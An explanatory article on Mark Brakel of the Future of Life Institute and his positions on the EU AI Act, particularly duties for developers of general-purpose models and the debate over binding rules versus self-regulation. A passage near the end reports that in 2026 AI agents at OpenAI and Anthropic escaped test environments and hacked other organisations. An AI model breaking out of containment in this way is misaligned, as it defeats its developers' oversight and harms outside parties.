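# Mark Brakel on European AI regulation: public statements and policy positions

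## Who is Mark Brakel, and what was Europe deciding about AI?

Mark Brakel is a former Dutch diplomat who directs global policy at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, especially artificial intelligence. Much of his public work concerns the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Brakel has argued that the companies that train the most versatile AI models should carry most of the law's duties, rather than the companies that build products on those models. He also campaigns for international rules, including a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action.

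### Career

Brakel has a bachelor's degree in Philosophy, Politics and Economics from Oxford and a master's from the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS), according to *Mark Brakel*, his staff biography at the Future of Life Institute. AIDAQ's conference speaker page, also titled *Mark Brakel*, also lists a Fulbright fellowship.

He then worked for the Dutch government, on Middle East policy in The Hague and as a diplomat at the Dutch embassy in Iraq. SCAI's *Mark Brakel* (2025) describes his job in The Hague as policy adviser. In Iraq, according to AIDAQ, he helped develop an entrepreneurship programme for young Iraqis. He had studied Arabic in Beirut, Damascus and Tunis. He also stood for the Dutch Parliament.

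The Future of Life Institute (FLI) hired Brakel in 2021 as its Director of European Policy. In January 2022, he and Risto Uuk, the other member of the EU team, took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can with limited means. In their opening post, they described Brakel's job as advocacy with the EU institutions in Brussels and in national capitals, to limit AI's risks to society and win European support for a weapons treaty.

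His role later expanded beyond Europe. WAICF's *Mark Brakel*, a speaker page for an AI festival in Cannes, lists him as Director of Policy, leading FLI's work in the EU, in the United States and at the UN. He is now Global Director of Policy. According to AIDAQ, he has briefed bodies including the European Parliament, the defence committee of the German Bundestag and a UN expert group on autonomous weapons.

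### FLI and its work in Europe

FLI was founded in 2014. Soon afterwards, Elon Musk funded its first grants to academic researchers in AI safety, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page, which counts more than 1,800 donations since. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a programmer who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a major unconditional gift, part of which FLI keeps as an endowment. FLI refuses donations from Big Tech, but the *About us* page on its AI Act website describes FLI as working closely with leading AI developers when it prepares its policy positions.

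More recent figures come from Germany, where organisations that lobby the federal parliament file an entry in a public register. The Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026) lists about €38.5 million in gifts to FLI in 2025. All but €20,000 to €40,000 of that was an unrestricted donation from the Lightcone Foundation. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile in a database of grantmakers, records that FLI established the Lightcone Foundation with a grant of $162.6 million in 2025. If this is right, the Lightcone donation is probably FLI's own money coming back to it rather than support from an outside donor, and the earlier gifts, Buterin's in particular, are a better guide to who pays for the work.

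Brakel and Uuk were FLI's first two EU staff, and at the end of January 2022 they were still its whole team in Brussels and were recruiting a policy analyst as the third member. FLI's number in the EU Transparency Register, the public list of organisations that try to influence the EU institutions, is 787064543128-10. Its first entry in the German register dates from 31 January 2022, the day the forum session opened. For 2025, FLI declared no spending and no full-time posts for lobbying in Germany, but it named Brakel, Anna Hehir and its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, as people who lobby there. The entry describes occasional events and direct meetings with politicians, so FLI may still have lobbied in Germany that year.

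By early 2022 the two-person team had produced a position paper on the AI Act, the website about the Act, comments to the Commission on liability for harm from AI, and a paper on AI and manipulation. It had also approached governments, including those of Sweden, Estonia, Belgium, the Netherlands and France. It did so partly because national governments negotiate EU laws in the Council, and the country that holds the Council's rotating presidency chairs the talks. France held the presidency at the time, and Czechia and Sweden were next.

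On a forum where many readers already worried about human extinction, Brakel and Uuk described FLI's two priorities in Europe as reducing the risk, including the existential risk, from increasingly powerful AI and regulating lethal autonomous weapons. The AI Act website, which is for anyone following the legislation, lists the same two priorities but words the first more mildly, as to "promote the beneficial development of artificial intelligence". FLI's declared aim for the AI Act itself was narrow. The Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Regelungsvorhabens* (2024), a register entry on this one law, lists it as the regulation of general-purpose AI models.

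Uuk's work is easy to confuse with Brakel's, since the two have written together and both speak for FLI on Europe. Brakel initially led advocacy, while Uuk was a policy researcher who had earlier studied trustworthy AI for the European Commission. Brakel is now responsible for FLI's policy work worldwide, and Uuk is Head of European Policy and Research. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Risto Uuk* page, Uuk also leads the EU AI Act Newsletter, which has more than 50,000 subscribers, and sits on the Estonian government's AI advisory board. The newsletter and FLI's recent European research are therefore poor evidence of Brakel's views unless his name is on them.

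The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) calls the Act a milestone "that we helped shape", and Uuk's biography credits him with a part in shaping its provisions on general-purpose AI. Brakel's biography contains no such claim. Neither text is independent evidence of FLI's influence, since an advocacy group has an incentive to overstate its own.

### A law that sorts AI by use

The AI Act starts from what people do with an AI system. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, set out its four categories of risk:

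- Unacceptable risk. The law bans these uses. Social scoring, which rates people on their behaviour, is one of them.
- High risk. These uses are legal but come with strict duties, and most of the Act's substantive rules are about them. They fall in areas that the law lists as sensitive, such as hiring.
- Limited risk. Here the duties are about transparency. A company that offers a chatbot, for instance, has to let people know that they are dealing with a machine.
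- Low or minimal risk. No specific duties apply.

The scheme resembles the EU's older rules for products such as toys and machinery, where a manufacturer has to show that a product is safe for its purpose before selling it. Its main legal basis is the EU's power to harmonise rules across the single market. Civil society groups and some academics objected early on that a product safety approach was too narrow for a technology that can harm people's fundamental rights. But the approach spares regulators from having to understand every algorithm. Once they know that a program sorts job applicants, they can tell which duties apply.

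This works as long as each program has a purpose, and for a long time each one did. Gstrein and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Bommasani and others, divide recent AI into three periods. From the mid-2000s, developers trained a separate model for each task, using data that people had labelled for it. Such models could be very narrow. For example, one that detected brain tumours well in scans from one medical centre did significantly worse on similar scans from another. In the early 2010s, developers learned to adapt a model trained for one task to a new one. From about 2020, they began to train very large models on enormous amounts of data, and found that a single model could serve a wide range of uses. Many of its abilities emerged from the data rather than from deliberate design.

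Researchers call these large models foundation models because developers build other products on them. General-purpose AI is the broader term for AI that can do many different tasks or that developers can adapt to do them. In the political debate of 2023, the two terms meant nearly the same thing. The models behind ChatGPT are the usual example of both.

A general-purpose model does not fit any of the four risk categories because it has no specific purpose whose risk could be rated. The same model can write a birthday poem and rank job applicants. The Commission's April 2021 draft dealt mainly with systems that companies put on the market for a stated use, so in practice the heavy obligations would apply only when someone used the model for a sensitive task.

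Suppose a large company (the upstream developer) trains a language model and sells access to it. A small software firm (a downstream developer) buys access and builds a tool that ranks CVs, and a supermarket chain (the deployer) uses the tool to pick people for interview. Hiring is on the list of sensitive uses, so the CV tool is a high-risk system. Under the logic of the 2021 draft, the software firm would have to show that the tool meets the strict requirements, including those on the quality of the training data, even though it never saw most of that data and cannot retrain the model. The large company can examine the data and retrain the model, but it might have no obligations under the Act because it sold only a model with no particular use.

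How much this matters depends on where the faults arise. Some arise downstream. For example, the software firm may tell the model to favour applicants who live near the shop. Others are in the model before the software firm touches it. Gstrein and colleagues cite a study of 14 language models that found built-in leanings in their answers to political questions, and other work in which users got round a model's safeguards with cleverly worded requests. Faults in the model can pass into every product built on it. A law that reaches only the last company in the chain leaves each firm using the model to find and patch the same defect separately, if it can. But the upstream developer cannot foresee every way its customers will use the model, and it has little control over what they add. Both points came up repeatedly in the years of negotiation that followed.

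### From the draft to the deal

In EU lawmaking, the Commission proposes a text, and the European Parliament and the Council each adopt a position on it. The three institutions then negotiate a final version in closed talks called the trilogue.

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, was the first to agree its position. It did so on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT and too early to take the chatbot's success into account. Under the Council's text, some of the duties for high-risk systems would also apply to general-purpose AI systems that could be put to a high-risk use. But the governments left the difficult question of how those duties should apply for the Commission to settle in a later act.

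ChatGPT then reached an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, a speed that surprised EU legislators. Parliament had not yet settled its position, so it had time to respond. Gstrein and colleagues consider the text it adopted on 14 June 2023 the first version of the Act to take full account of general-purpose AI. The text defined foundation models and general-purpose AI systems separately and set requirements for the models themselves.

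Gstrein and colleagues explain the reasoning by citing Kai Zenner, who ran the office of Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat in the Parliament. Zenner said the aim was to consider the whole value chain, from a model's training to its final use. If the upstream developer has to look and test for risks early, it can deal with a problem such as language bias whatever product later uses the model. If it also has to document its work, companies further down the chain have some idea of what they are buying. Parliament also shifted the Act's emphasis from pure product safety towards fundamental rights.

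Several governments resisted when the trilogue turned to these questions in the autumn of 2023. Gstrein and colleagues name France, Germany, Italy and Spain. In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed a lighter alternative for foundation models. General-purpose AI became one of the most disputed subjects of the negotiation, alongside the limits on police use of facial recognition, and it was the subject on which FLI pressed hardest. Brakel and Uuk wrote a position paper for the negotiators, which recommended, among other things, that the law treat foundation models and generative AI as kinds of general-purpose AI, with no separate regime for either.

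The institutions reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023, after a final session of 36 hours. They kept binding rules for general-purpose AI but dropped the separate category of foundation models. All providers of general-purpose models would have some duties, and those whose models carried a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, would have more. The final Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however its developer brings it to market. It defines a general-purpose AI system as one that is based on such a model and can serve a variety of purposes, whether people use it directly or build it into other AI systems.

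## Why does Brakel want the original developers held responsible, and did the law follow?

The final Act imposes duties on every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. FLI had asked for such duties since at least May 2022, and Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *FLI Position Paper*, argued for them in detail during the trilogue. They argue that the company that trains a model should carry most of the responsibility for it, because the firms that build on the model cannot repair it. The law adopted part of their position. It regulates the original developers, but it lets them assess their own models and does not require them to check on their customers. It also contains a weaker version of an exemption that Brakel and Uuk wanted deleted.

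### From stated purposes to original developers

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its first comment on the Commission's draft, the *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021), on 4 August 2021 and named only itself as author. Student notes on the paper, *Brakel2021FLIPosition*, cite the submission to the Commission under Brakel's name, so he probably presented the position, but the wording may not be his.

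FLI objected that the draft sorted AI systems by the few purposes their makers stated. It expected future systems to be even more general than GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, so it wanted an assessment of every intended use and of foreseeable misuse. It also warned of harms that are negligible for each individual but large for society. Its example, according to a second set of notes (*FutureOfLifeInstitute2021PositionPaperAIAct*), was targeting voters.

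By May 2022 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was focusing on which company should do this work. Its unsigned paper *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) lists Uuk as the contact and takes much of its argument from ALLAI, an organisation that promotes responsible AI. ALLAI warned that if the law left out general-purpose systems, small firms might find compliance too expensive or technically impossible, and could lose access to the best systems. BusinessEurope, which represents employers, predicted nearly the opposite, that broad rules for general-purpose AI would cut Europe off from systems that use it in high-risk areas.

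FLI proposed that developers meet the requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in full, and the other high-risk requirements as far as possible. They would also have to consider foreseeable misuse, look regularly for new risks, register their systems in an EU database and pass an outside assessment before sale. A company that adapted the system for a high-risk use could also become a provider, so one product might have several providers. In an op-ed the same month, which Open Future's *Future of Life Institute's op-ed on GPAI* (2022) quotes, Kris Shrishak and Uuk instead wanted the law to treat developers as providers, and companies that apply the systems to specific tasks simply as users.

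### The argument of July 2023

In the next paper, Brakel and Uuk argue that a firm that buys access to a model cannot meet requirements about its data and design, because the company that trained the model chose both. They add that the training company knows the model better than its customers do, which makes it best placed to assess the risks. They describe the original developers as almost exclusively large multinationals from the US or China, which can absorb the costs of compliance more easily than a small European firm.

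They add that it makes sense to deal with a flaw at its source, and that a clear division of duties would help European firms switch to European model suppliers once those suppliers have matured.

The argument about data and design is the strongest of these, since it applies to anyone who trains a model. The argument about money applies only to rich developers, yet the paper's definition includes open-source software, which a small team can release. The argument about knowledge holds only in relative terms, since Brakel and Uuk themselves write that developers may release models without fully understanding the harm those models can do. They conclude from this that outside auditors should check the developers' work.

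The paper would make downstream companies, all of which it calls deployers, responsible for human oversight, quality management, technical documentation and logging for their particular use, and any extra tests of accuracy and robustness. Brakel and Uuk consider these duties especially important for new uses that the developer may not foresee. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) analyses the final law using similar principles, including control and foreseeability. These principles can place responsibility on different companies, since the developer controls the model but the firm that sells a hiring tool can better foresee what will go wrong in hiring.

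In 2023 a group of AI researchers with 57 co-signatories, like FLI, argued against exempting the original developers, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*. Any agreement between the final law and Brakel and Uuk's position is therefore weak evidence that they influenced the law.

### One hiring tool under three sets of rules

Suppose that the firm behind the CV-screening tool has ten employees. Under the Council's text, the large company whose model it uses would have had to meet some high-risk requirements. But Article 4c of that text would have freed a developer that excluded all high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system. (FLI's May 2022 paper also proposed an "Article 4c", but that one was about when other companies become providers.)

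| | The company that trained the model | The ten-person firm |
|---|---|---|
| Council text | No duties if Article 4c applies; otherwise some high-risk requirements, with details to follow | All the duties of a provider of a high-risk system |
| Brakel and Uuk | Parliament's duties for foundation models, an outside assessment before sale, built-in logging, and checks on what the firm does with the model | Oversight, documentation, logging, quality management and extra tests for the hiring use; reports of risks to the developer |
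| Final Act | Documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content; more duties if the model carries systemic risk | All the duties of a provider of a high-risk system |

Brakel and Uuk write that Article 4c would protect developers even if they were fully aware that their systems posed a significant risk. This somewhat overstates the case, because the clause they quote withdraws the exemption from a developer with good reason to expect misuse. A company with thousands of business customers might well have had such a reason, but a regulator would have had to prove it, and until then the ten-person firm would have carried the burden alone.

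Under the final Act, the firm is a provider because it develops a high-risk system and sells it under its own name. The supermarket that uses the tool has lighter duties, such as following the instructions and assigning people to oversee the system. Adapting the model would not normally make the firm responsible for the model itself. The Commission's July 2025 guidance, which CMS's *General-purpose AI models* summarises, treats only some modifiers as new model providers. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that the modification must take more than a third of the computing power used for the original training, a threshold that a ten-person firm will rarely come near.

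The tool might rank women lower for engineering jobs because of a bias in the underlying model. The firm has to look for such a bias and deal with it. In the European Commission's official text, *Article 53* requires the developer to give the firm enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, but it doesn't require the developer to remove the bias. The firm can test, filter and adjust, or change supplier. This arrangement is better than the Council's, but the firm still has to work around a problem that only the developer can remove from the model.

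### What happened to the paper's demands

Brakel and Uuk wanted one broad definition rather than separate rules for foundation models. They warned that if foundation models faced stricter rules, a developer might bar other firms from building on its system to avoid them. By their reading, GPT-4 was a foundation model in 2023, but Anthropic's Claude was not, since Anthropic offered it only as a standalone product.

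They largely got what they wanted when the negotiators dropped the separate category. The Council's earlier definition, which AlgorithmWatch quotes, depended on what the provider intended the system to do, whereas the final one depends on what the model can do. The Act has two tiers, but it separates them by capability rather than business model. Under Article 51 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the law presumes that a model belongs in the upper tier if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate models for that tier.

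**Logging.** The paper proposed requiring developers to build automatic event records into general-purpose systems and having deployers report risks back to them, much as software users report bugs. The Act requires such records only for high-risk systems. If the supermarket notices a risk, it must tell the authorities and the ten-person firm that provides the tool, but it has no duty to tell the company that trained the model. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, but this is separate from the deployer-to-developer reporting that Brakel and Uuk proposed.

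Legislators did not adopt third-party conformity assessment, one of the paper's most demanding proposals. Brakel and Uuk wanted an accredited outside body to examine a developer's quality management and technical documentation before sale, because large models have abilities that nobody predicted and companies should not police themselves. Under the final Act, providers of models with systemic risk evaluate their own models, including by trying to make them misbehave. Article 43 also lets providers of hiring systems, such as the CV tool, do their own assessments. The tool can therefore reach the market without an accredited body having examined either it or the underlying model.

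Article 4c was deleted, and a model company cannot escape Article 53 by forbidding high-risk uses. A weaker form of the clause remains in Article 25(2), according to the European Commission's *Article 25*, the official text as amended in July 2026. When a customer turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider has to help the customer comply, unless it clearly specified that its system was not for high-risk use.

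The 2024 wording, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25* reproduces, mentioned only the duty to hand over documentation here. The amended version also names the duty to cooperate and spells out what cooperation includes, such as information about known failures and access for testing. This makes suppliers' duties towards high-risk customers more precise, and makes it clearer that suppliers can avoid those duties by refusing such customers.

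Article 25(4) may matter more to the ten-person firm. It requires a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information, access and help it will provide, and it has no exclusion clause. But a supplier that forbids hiring tools is unlikely to sign such an agreement. The AI Office was still preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain in June 2026, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

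Brakel and Uuk wanted the words "society as a whole" in the general definition of significant risk and in the test for high-risk systems, echoing a concern FLI raised in 2021. Nearly the same words are now in the definition of systemic risk, which applies to the most capable models. The test for high-risk systems in Article 6 still refers to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act separately covers part of FLI's example by listing systems meant to influence elections as high-risk.

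**An independent AI Office.** The paper called for a new EU agency that would hold regular talks with developers and civil society, give vetted researchers access to advanced models and receive information about planned releases. The EU created an AI Office, but as part of the Commission. The July 2026 amendment, the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, strengthened the office, which now generally also supervises AI systems whose maker belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. The ten-person firm would answer to a national authority, while the AI Office would normally supervise a hiring tool made by the large company itself.

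Brakel and Uuk also wanted the rules for general-purpose AI in the law itself, whereas the Council had left them to a later act. The AI Act met this demand by setting out the main duties in Articles 53 and 55, although Article 56 leaves much of the detail to the voluntary Code of Practice.

### The cost of know-your-customer checks

The Act does not include the paper's proposed know-your-customer checks. Under Brakel and Uuk's draft clause, a developer would ask its customers what they intended to build and how they planned to modify the system, then check regularly whether they used it as declared. If it found a risk, it could ask for changes or restrict or withdraw access. Article 55 requires some developers to mitigate systemic risks from the use of their models but does not mention customer checks, which are one way to do that.

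There is a case for the checks because a small firm may create a risk without knowing it, and a developer with many customers may recognise a pattern that no single customer can see. Banks already run similar checks.

But the ten-person firm would have to describe its product to a much larger company that could build a rival. Brakel and Uuk anticipated this in their draft recital, the explanatory text that accompanies the clause. It limits checks to what is necessary and proportionate, protects trade secrets, and bars developers from obtaining information that could raise competition concerns. These are sensible aims, but the draft has no mechanism to achieve them. For example, it does not require developers to keep the information from their product teams, and it gives customers no appeal if they lose access.

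Privacy is a bigger gap. To check how the firm uses the model, the developer might have to look at the data that passes through it, which here means job applicants' CVs. The recital refers to the "legitimate interests of both parties", meaning the two companies. EU data protection law would still protect the applicants, but the clause would give developers a new reason to look at their data.

Brakel and Uuk expected the checks to be a light burden because they would probably apply only to select customers, but their draft clause doesn't include that limit. The clause would also be hard to apply to open-source models, since a developer cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. They cite a Microsoft proposal to require checks only in sensitive areas. That narrower version seems easier to defend because it could focus on customers who might cause severe harm and exempt most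 small firms.

### The law in December 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

The high-risk rules were due to start on that second date, but the EU postponed them shortly before. They now apply to stand-alone systems, including hiring tools, from 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports, and to systems embedded in products from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. In the amending law, legislators attributed the postponement mainly to delays in technical standards and in national arrangements for supervision and assessment.

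For now, the company behind the model has duties, while the ten-person firm does not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements. Brakel and Uuk wanted the burden to fall on the original developer, but this is happening as a side effect of the delay, which leaves job applicants without the protection that the high-risk rules would give them. The amendment will also help the firm later by extending a simplified form of quality management from microenterprises, which have fewer than ten employees, to all small and medium-sized firms. With ten employees, the firm was just too large to qualify before.

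The Act says little about who compensates people when AI causes harm. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help victims obtain evidence and prove their case. The Future of Life Institute published a paper on the proposal in November 2023, according to its *EU AI Act* page. The Commission announced in its February 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. The withdrawal bears on one of Brakel and Uuk's complaints, that downstream firms face serious obstacles to redress when a developer's system causes harm.

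The first major test of the model rules may involve OpenAI and Anthropic. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at both companies broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the EU's inquiry in October. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies to its requests for information. It can fine a company up to 3% of yearly sales.

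Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research or development before bringing them to market, and both incidents happened during tests. But *Article 55* requires providers to assess systemic risks that stem from a model's development, and the exemption may not apply if the model was already on sale. Customer checks would not have helped, because the developers were running the models themselves, and an outside assessment before sale might have come too late. The most relevant of Brakel and Uuk's demands is probably a less prominent one, that developers tell the AI Office their release plans for systems still under development. Even then, the regulator would not have known how safely the developers were testing those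 systems.

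## How does Brakel answer the case against strict rules?

Although Brakel lobbies for regulation, he grants that laws are slow, delay some benefits and can favour large companies over small ones. But he thinks a law that turns out too weak is much harder to fix than one that is too strict, and that companies under commercial pressure will not restrain themselves for long. Both claims have held up fairly well since 2023. His weakest answer is about what regulation costs European firms.

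Most of these arguments come from the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Mark Brakel on the UK AI Summit*, a podcast he recorded on 2 November 2023, the second day of the British government's AI safety summit. The interviewer, Gus Docker, is a colleague at FLI who raised the standard objections but rarely pressed them, so the critics' own versions are a harder test of Brakel's arguments.

### Slow laws and stale laws

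Docker suggested that AI policy might be too slow to matter, and he had a point. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply 32 months after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the Commission couldn't enforce them for another year. Brakel largely conceded this, saying there may be a massive problem if dangerous AI arrives before the rules do. But he didn't see it as a reason to stop working on policy, since other people can work on technical safety in the meantime.

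Brakel's better argument is that governments should start early. When he joined FLI, many people in AI safety told him to leave policy alone for a few years and involve governments once the systems became dangerous. He found this "deeply frustrating". A government needs time to set up a department and hire people who understand the technology, so one that waits until the systems are dangerous will have nobody ready to act.

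That answers people who would rather wait, but not the legal scholar Thibault Schrepel, who thinks that rigid rules go out of date however early legislators start. In *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* (The Regulatory Review, 2025), Schrepel responded to the economist Mario Draghi's call for a pause in the Act. He argued that a pause would only delay the same rigid rules, and that the law needs built-in ways to track its effects and change course.

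Brakel comes closest to a reply in the podcast when he defends "constructive ambiguity". Docker had complained that AI bills rely on words such as "reasonable" and "proportional". Brakel wants bills to use such words, because legislators who define every risk precisely have to start again whenever a new one appears. He also expects most companies to follow the intention of a rule without a court forcing them to.

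Vague wording causes problems, though, and Brakel himself gave the example of the Commission's draft ban on "subliminal" manipulation by AI. He told Docker that nobody really knows what the word means. A year earlier he had worried that it would create loopholes, according to a NEWS.am summary of a November 2022 Politico profile of FLI. A small company may avoid the whole area to be safe, while one with a large legal department can live with such a word or exploit it.

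People who worked on the Act disagree about what its history shows. Uuk, in an essay for Tech Policy Press, argues that the EU adapted well because it revised the law during the negotiations and created institutions that can refine it. Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's principal drafter at the Commission, recalls "enormous time pressure" and "apocalyptic scenarios" after ChatGPT appeared, according to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*. FLI added to that pressure with its open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in AI development. Mazzini complains that the EU dealt with general-purpose AI too hastily, which is nearly the reverse of Docker's complaint.

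### Which mistake is easier to undo?

Docker asked why Brakel worried more about too little regulation than too much. Brakel answered that legislators have little political incentive to fill the gaps in a first AI law, because passing a second one brings them no celebration and little press coverage. If the first law is too strict, society loses some benefits until politicians roll it back, which Brakel thought might take a couple of decades. Docker pointed out that regulations are hard to get rid of too. Brakel agreed, but said that a substantial risk of extinction makes some delay worth tolerating.

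That last step will persuade only people who share his view of the risk. His political claim doesn't depend on that step, and later events mostly support the claim. In November 2025, after intense pressure from tech companies and the Trump administration, the Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act (Heesen and Ekstrand, 2025, *EU proposal to delay parts of its AI Act*). The amendment was law by the following July. The Commission also withdrew the AI Liability Directive, which would have filled a gap. In October 2026, Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, was still discussing with Jahangir the case for a replacement (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

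Loosening the law took about eight months, far less than Brakel's couple of decades, while the attempt to add to it failed. But the amendment that loosened the law also gave the AI Office more powers. Legislators can apparently tighten an AI law, at least when the same package includes something industry wants.

### The cost to European firms

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects to what Brakel asked for. Helzer, writing for the Chamber, argues that the Act puts its heaviest burdens on the developers of general-purpose AI, that most of these developers are American, and that European firms depend on their models. If the developers keep their products out of Europe, the small firms that Brakel wants to protect will suffer.

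Helzer's adoption figures are less convincing. In 2024, 13.5% of EU enterprises used AI, while 98% of small American businesses used at least one "AI-enabled tool". The two figures measure different things, and none of the Act's duties applied in 2024.

Brakel and Uuk had replied to this kind of objection in their July 2023 paper. They wrote that investment in computing power, data and talent, not regulation, would decide the fate of European AI. London, outside the EU, had more AI talent than Paris, Berlin, Madrid and Amsterdam combined. OpenAI had 25 times the advanced computing capacity of the United Kingdom, and they thought the UK was probably ahead of any single EU country.

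Both gaps existed before the AI Act applied to anyone, so the Act didn't cause them. But the figures don't show whether the Act will widen them, and investors do consider future rules when they decide where to put their money. A critic could even cite London as evidence of the benefits of being outside EU law, although the city built much of its lead while Britain was still a member.

Brakel and Uuk also argued that strict rules can help an industry, citing commercial aviation as an example. They wrote that heavy regulation had encouraged a "race to the top" in safety, and that the risk of dying fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008 while the distance passengers flew grew by 5% a year. They gave no source for either figure. Growth of 5% a year would amount to about 63% over the decade.

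This is a good counterexample to the claim that strict safety rules stop an industry from growing, but poor evidence that the rules caused either trend. Aircraft and navigation equipment improved, incomes rose, and airlines had their own reasons to avoid crashes. European governments had also spent the years before 1998 removing limits on fares and routes, which probably helped traffic to grow. Separating out the effect of regulation would require a similar industry without it, or a rule change that affected only some airlines. Aviation regulators could also learn from decades of accidents, while AI regulators have a short record to work from.

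In the podcast, Brakel also argued that many of the benefits people want from AI come from narrow systems, such as DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, or software for self-driving cars. Rules aimed at ever larger general-purpose models would not affect these systems, so "you can have your cake and eat it". This argument holds only where narrow systems are the best tools for the job, because rules that slow down a better general-purpose model also delay its benefits.

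Docker also asked whether the leading AI companies want regulation because it keeps out competitors. Brakel said he worried about this "somewhat". He compared AI to medicine, where licensing means that your grandmother can no longer sell her potion as a cure. Licensing concentrated the market, and society accepted that because it wanted drugs that work. This answer is hard to reconcile with the hope in the July 2023 paper that European model suppliers will mature and win customers from the Americans. If regulation favours companies that are already large, it will hurt those suppliers.

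### Can companies regulate themselves?

In the weeks before the summit, several AI companies were promoting "responsible scaling" policies, in which a company states in advance which dangerous abilities it will test for as its models grow and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic had published a version with ascending safety levels.

Brakel thought these commitments were useful, partly because they help policymakers see what rules might look like. But he agreed with the critics who said putting "responsible" in front of "scaling" doesn't make AI safe. The policies didn't require companies to register their models, and they didn't settle who is liable if a model causes massive harm. He also doubted that good intentions would survive competition. He said employees of an oil company may worry about climate change without being able to change what the company does.

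He even hoped that the word "evals", the industry's shorthand for tests of a model's abilities, would disappear, because in his view anyone can evaluate anything. He preferred "audit", as in finance, where an independent auditor with official standing checks a company against measures it doesn't control, and failure has consequences.

Some advocates of responsible scaling told Docker's side of the debate to settle for that approach because nothing stronger was politically possible. Brakel disagreed. He said that in February 2023 he would have laughed at anyone who predicted a government summit on AI safety that November, with more to follow. With politics moving so fast, he wasn't sure that it was "the time for pragmatism".

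Brakel's position met political opposition sixteen days later. On 18 November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper on foundation models, Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reports. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*. They argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI rather than in the technology itself. Companies would face no sanctions at first. The EU would set up a penalty system only after companies had systematically broken the codes and the failures had been properly analysed, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre explains.

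The French company Mistral had lobbied for lighter rules. Fortune (2023) reported that Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder who was France's digital minister until 2022, led its efforts. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, publicly attacked him for it. Axel Voss said that Parliament could not accept the proposal, and Amnesty International also opposed it.

CEPS (2023), a Brussels think tank, published a more careful case for starting with voluntary codes. Its commentary suggested "sunrise clauses", advance warnings to an industry that regulation will follow if specific problems persist, such as developers withholding information from the firms that use their models. Companies would then have a reason to take a code seriously, and legislators could see which problems remained before writing rules to address them.

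The Future of Life Institute (FLI) replied to the three governments in *Protect the EU AI Act*, an unsigned text that Brakel may have helped write. FLI said that OpenAI charges for access to its models, so a model is already a product. It dismissed the comparison of general-purpose AI to a hammer, which nobody blames for its misuse, as the logic of "guns don't kill people". It also rejected the governments' idea of relying on model cards, short documents in which developers describe their own models, because Google researchers had introduced these in 2019 and companies already used them widely.

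FLI objected mainly that codes are not binding. Companies can interpret them selectively or leave, as X (formerly Twitter) did when it quit the EU's code on disinformation and the Commission could not stop it. FLI overstated when it wrote that the three countries wanted to exempt foundation models "entirely", since the countries proposed codes and possible later sanctions. But FLI was right that their plan lacked enforcement when enforcement would first matter.

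### The Code of Practice as a test

The EU ended up with both a law and a code. The Commission published the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The companies responded in different ways:

- OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed all of it. So did Germany's Aleph Alpha, which FLI had named along with Mistral as a likely beneficiary of the three governments' plan.
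- Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.
- Meta refused. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

No large Chinese developer was on the Commission's list when it came out in August 2025.

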